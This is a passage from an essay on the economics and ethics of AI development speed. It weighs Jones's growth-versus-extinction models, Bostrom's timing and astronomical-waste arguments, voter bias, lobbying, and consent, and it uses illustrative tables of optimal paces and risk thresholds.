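The difference can be large in the three-outcome model. If the eight people who want a pace of 8 care no more than anyone else but are ten times as rich, they will pay ten times as much for the same welfare. The pace that maximizes net benefit in dollars is then 5.28, while the utilitarian optimum is still 3.32. A government that relied on cost-benefit analysis in dollars would go faster than the 4.45 that lobbying produced, even if it accepted no money from anyone.

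Weighting dollars by the welfare they bring doesn't always favour caution. Customers probably keep most of the value of an innovation, and if faster AI makes food and medicine cheaper, the gains to poor customers count for more than equal gains to founders.

### How much risk extra consumption is worth

The same idea, that each additional dollar matters less, helps to determine how much danger people should accept for the sake of growth. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, models a society that can run an AI system for as many years as it likes. Each year raises consumption by g and brings a probability δ that everybody dies. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as

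δ × v < g

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For an average American, Jones puts a year of life at $250,000 and consumption at $40,000, so v is about 6. If AI raised growth to 10% a year, the average American should accept an annual risk of up to 10%/6, or about 1.7%.

As people get richer, v rises, because their lives are worth more to them and extra consumption adds less to their welfare. How fast it rises depends on risk aversion, written γ. Welfare is logarithmic when γ is 1. When γ is 2, doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of their next dollar to a quarter. The table shows the best choice when growth is 10% and the risk of extinction is 1% a year.

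| Risk aversion (γ) | Years to run the AI | Consumption multiplies by | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2% instead, the best choice is to stop immediately in all three cases. Jones says he made up the risk figures, so the table is a guide to what matters, not a forecast.

When γ is 2 or more, welfare has an upper limit, however much people consume. At γ = 2 and today's American living standards, unlimited consumption would raise a person's welfare by only a sixth, so nobody should accept more than a one-in-seven chance of death to get it.

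Poorer people should accept more risk. At γ = 2, someone with half the average American's consumption should tolerate an annual risk of 4% for 10% growth, and someone with twice the average should tolerate less than 0.8%. This assumes that AI raises everybody's consumption at the same rate. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extends the model to include growth that would happen without AI, which matters because only the additional growth is a benefit of AI.

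Longer lives change the answer most. Jones finds that large risks can be worth taking if AI also cuts mortality, because extra years of life don't lose their value as fast as extra consumption does. If AI doubled everyone's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 80 and changed nothing else, accepting a one-off risk below 50% would raise expected years of life, whatever the value of γ. Discounting future years at 3% a year would lower that limit to about 23%.

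### The patients who would live

The people faster medicine would save are badly represented because most of them, like future victims of gun violence, don't yet know who they are. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes the case for them by counting only people alive today. He compares developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, because without it everyone now alive will die of something else.

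One analysis assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could give them about 1,400 by holding their risk of death at a healthy 20-year-old's level. Compared with never building it, launching it would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everybody is below 97%. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% limit depends on valuing a year in the thirteenth century of a person's life as much as next year. With Bostrom's death rates and a 3% discount rate, the limit falls to 44%. If, in addition, a successful launch has only a one-in-ten chance of curing ageing and otherwise changes nothing, the limit falls to 7%.

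In practice the choice is usually when to build superintelligence, not whether to. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assumes that safety research reduces the risk each year while people go on dying. It calculates the best delay, without discounting, for many combinations of starting risk and yearly safety progress. If safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months when the risk starts at 20% and over nine years when it starts at 50%. If safety work cuts the risk by only a hundredth each year, it is best not to wait in either case, because too many people would die before the delay did much good.

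These delays are probably too short. The model uses a 2.5% chance of dying each year for everybody, to get an average of 40 remaining years. That would mean about 200 million deaths a year worldwide. Bostrom puts the real number at 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year, which is under 0.8% of the population. Most people die later than the model assumes, so fewer would die during a short delay. With a death rate of 0.8% and his other assumptions unchanged, the best delay for a starting risk of 20% rises from eight months to more than ten years.

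Readers raised other objections on LessWrong, where *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also appeared. One pointed out that the calculation omits the possibility that a badly aligned AI, or one aligned only to a few powerful people, leaves everyone else in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death. Another asked why the main analysis gave so little room to medical research that doesn't need superintelligence. Bostrom accepted that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait.

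### People not yet born and people abroad

The same philosopher reached a nearly opposite conclusion when he counted future people. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates that the stars of our galactic supercluster could support 10^23 human beings, so every second's delay in settling them forfeits more than ten trillion potential lives. He still puts safety ahead of speed, because a civilisation that might last a billion years would lose only 1% of its future to a delay of ten million years, but all of it to extinction. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years.

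The argument depends on counting a future person's welfare almost as much as a present person's. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a one-percentage-point cut in risk is worth only about a year's delay. Some philosophers also deny that a person who never exists has lost anything. The argument favours safety, so it supports slowing down only if that reduces the risk.

People who agree on the facts can still disagree about when to launch AI, depending on whether they count future people. Suppose launching now carries a 5% risk of extinction, and each year of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Waiting a year then lowers the risk by half a percentage point, so someone who cares only about their own survival and has a 0.8% chance of dying that year should want to launch now. If humanity's chance of going extinct from other causes is 0.1% a year, someone who cares only about humanity's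 survival should wait about 16 years, until the risk from AI is below 1%. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) analyses this trade-off. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and he found that selfish actors should accept even more risk.

Voters may already give future people some weight. On LessWrong, one critic of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* cited climate rules designed for decades ahead and plans to store nuclear waste for centuries. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on present citizens and leave large debts to later ones. If voters care about future people, their poll answers already reflect part of those people's interests, and adding those interests in full would count that part twice.

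Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that democratic governments can't base policy on the full argument about future generations, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now. They add that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Jones (2025) supports that claim with numbers in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* Valued as before, a 1% risk of death is equivalent to a loss of $100,000 for each American, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Even without counting future people, his baseline assumptions imply that the best response is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year on reducing the risk. He assumes that this spending can remove a good part of the danger. His result supports funding safety research, which a country can do without slowing AI down.

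Counting foreigners' welfare strengthens the case for both caution and speed. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so they would suffer about 4% of the deaths in a global catastrophe. Even a perfectly informed American majority could therefore accept a risk that the world as a whole should refuse, much as Olson's small organised group ignores costs that fall mainly on others. But most of the 62 million people who die each year are also foreigners, and many of them would welcome faster medical progress if it reached them.

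### Where the optimum falls

Adding absent people to the model of a hundred can easily change the ranking. Majority rule gave a pace of 2 and lobbying gave 4.45. The table lists hypothetical groups of absent people, with each group's weight expressed as a number of present people.

| Who counts besides the hundred | Optimum | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3.32 | Between the two outcomes |
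| Future people who want 0, weight 100 | 1.66 | Slower than the majority wants |
| Patients who want 10, weight 50 | 5.55 | Faster than lobbying gives |
| Both groups | 3.33 | Between the two outcomes |

If patients want a pace of 10, giving them a weight of only about 21 moves the optimum above the lobbying outcome. If future people want a pace of 0, they need a weight of about 67 to move it below the majority's choice. This difference is partly due to the scale, since most of the hundred want a pace close to 0 and far from 10.

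In the published models, the optimal pace of AI development is slower than the majority wants if AI gives people few extra years of life and the risk is high. For example, Jones advises stopping at once when the annual risk is 2%, but YouGov found in September 2026 that very few Americans want to stop AI completely. Giving future people full weight also makes the optimal pace slower than the majority wants if a long delay makes AI safer.

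If only people alive today count and AI soon cures ageing, the best pace of AI development can be faster than any lobbyists have won. In one case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI) is five years away by default and the risk starts at 20%. If society could speed up the work, the best plan would be to reach AGI at once, study the finished system for 1.3 years and then launch it, because the model assumes that safety research goes fastest once researchers have the real system to examine. If nobody can shorten the five years, the best plan is to pause for about nine months at the end of them.

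That second plan is slower than competing firms would choose but may still be faster than the median voter would like, so it is the most likely of these to fall between the two outcomes. It also depends on whether a government could stop every leading developer at the right moment. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. For example, it could come too early and use up the public's patience, or it could move the work into military programmes.

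### When people want the wrong thing

A utilitarian cares about what would make people's lives go well, and people can be wrong about that. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that voters are wrong in predictable ways. If ignorant voters guessed at random, their errors would cancel out. When 99% of voters choose randomly between two options and 1% know which is better, the better option wins with 50.5% of the vote. But if the 99% favour the worse option by 52 to 48, the better one gets only 48.5%.

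Caplan used a 1996 survey to compare the views of about 1,500 members of the public with those of 250 economists. He found that the public consistently underestimated the benefits of markets, of dealing with foreigners and of saving labour, and was too gloomy about the economy. He thought people kept such beliefs because they were comforting and a voter loses nothing by being wrong when one vote almost never decides an election.

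Some of these biases would make people too cautious about AI, especially the worry that saving labour destroys jobs. Distrust of foreigners may do the opposite by making a race with China look more necessary than it is. Caplan's method also depends on experts knowing better than the public, but experts have no settled view on the risk of catastrophe. In a 2025 Pew Research Center comparison, 56% of AI experts and 17% of the public expected AI to be good for the country over the next 20 years, yet more than half of each group worried that the government would do too little to regulate it. The public may be too pessimistic about AI and still be right to want more rules.

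The people who build AI also have incentives that could bias their judgement. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave students the same file on a road accident, randomly assigned them to argue for the injured motorcyclist or the driver, and paid them for accurately predicting the judge's award. Students assigned to the motorcyclist predicted awards about $14,500 higher than those assigned to the driver. A founder's shares in an AI company can presumably shift judgement too, since an assigned role and a few dollars did so here.

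Caplan's reasoning applies to developers. A firm that misjudges what customers want loses money, so it has a strong reason to get that right, but a firm that underestimates a risk to the whole world keeps its profits until the disaster happens. Selection makes this worse even if everybody is honest, because among people capable of starting an AI laboratory, those who think the danger is small are more likely to do it. For the same reason, the most worried people end up campaigning for a pause.

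Whether lobbying or majority rule comes closer to the true optimum can depend on who is mistaken. If the 64 cautious people would want a pace of 4 instead of 2 once they understood the facts, the true optimum is 4.60, and lobbying happens to produce a pace close to that, 4.45. If instead the eight people who want a pace of 8 would want 2, the optimum is 2.84, and majority rule comes much closer than lobbying does.

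Lobbying might help by correcting voters' and legislators' mistakes, but only if what lobbies say depends on the facts. Suppose a legislator thinks a safety law has an even chance of being ruinously expensive, and that companies would call it ruinous 95% of the time if it were and 90% of the time if it weren't. After hearing companies make that claim, the legislator should raise the estimate from 50% to only 51%. A company that admits its own product is dangerous gives better evidence, although it may hope to burden its rivals.

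Other industries' claims have a mixed record. In 2006 a federal judge found that American tobacco companies had deceived the public about the dangers of smoking for decades. But the industry was closer than voters to scientific opinion on genetically modified food. A 2014 Pew survey found that 88% of scientists thought it was safe to eat, compared with 37% of the public. We know who was right in both cases because independent researchers could test the products. They can also test an AI company's claims about the cost of an audit or what a model can do today, but not yet its claims about the chance of a catastrophe. Lobbying is therefore least likely to inform anyone about the question that matters most to the optimal speed of development.

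### Equality and consent

Someone might accept all this arithmetic and still reject total welfare as the standard. One reason is political equality, the idea that citizens are entitled to an equal say because they are equals. On this view, a billionaire who buys extra influence wrongs other citizens even if the resulting policy is better. In 2010, the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed as a compromise that people should have power in proportion to their stake in a decision. A patient or an exposed worker would then have more say than someone barely affected. Their proposal does not justify lobbying, which gives people influence in proportion to their money and organisation.

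Consent also matters, since a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient, even to add years to the patient's life. A LessWrong critic of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that its surgery comparison leaves out the patient's wishes and lets a utilitarian planner decide. Bostrom replied that he was working out what one moral view implies, not endorsing it as the whole truth. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, finds acceleration abhorrent in the present circumstances, although on Bostrom's assumptions he is old enough, at 58, to gain more than most people from an early launch.

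Requiring everyone's consent would forbid almost any policy, including letting people drive, since every driver puts strangers at some risk. Slowing AI development also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, including patients who will die before a treatment arrives. A majority of Americans can't consent for the 96% of humanity who have no vote in the United States. Many people think that killing someone is worse than failing to save them. On that view, a developer who causes a catastrophe does a greater wrong than a government that delays a cure, even if the same number of people die. Utilitarians see no difference between the two. Anyone who thinks killing is worse still has to decide how many delayed cures would outweigh that difference.
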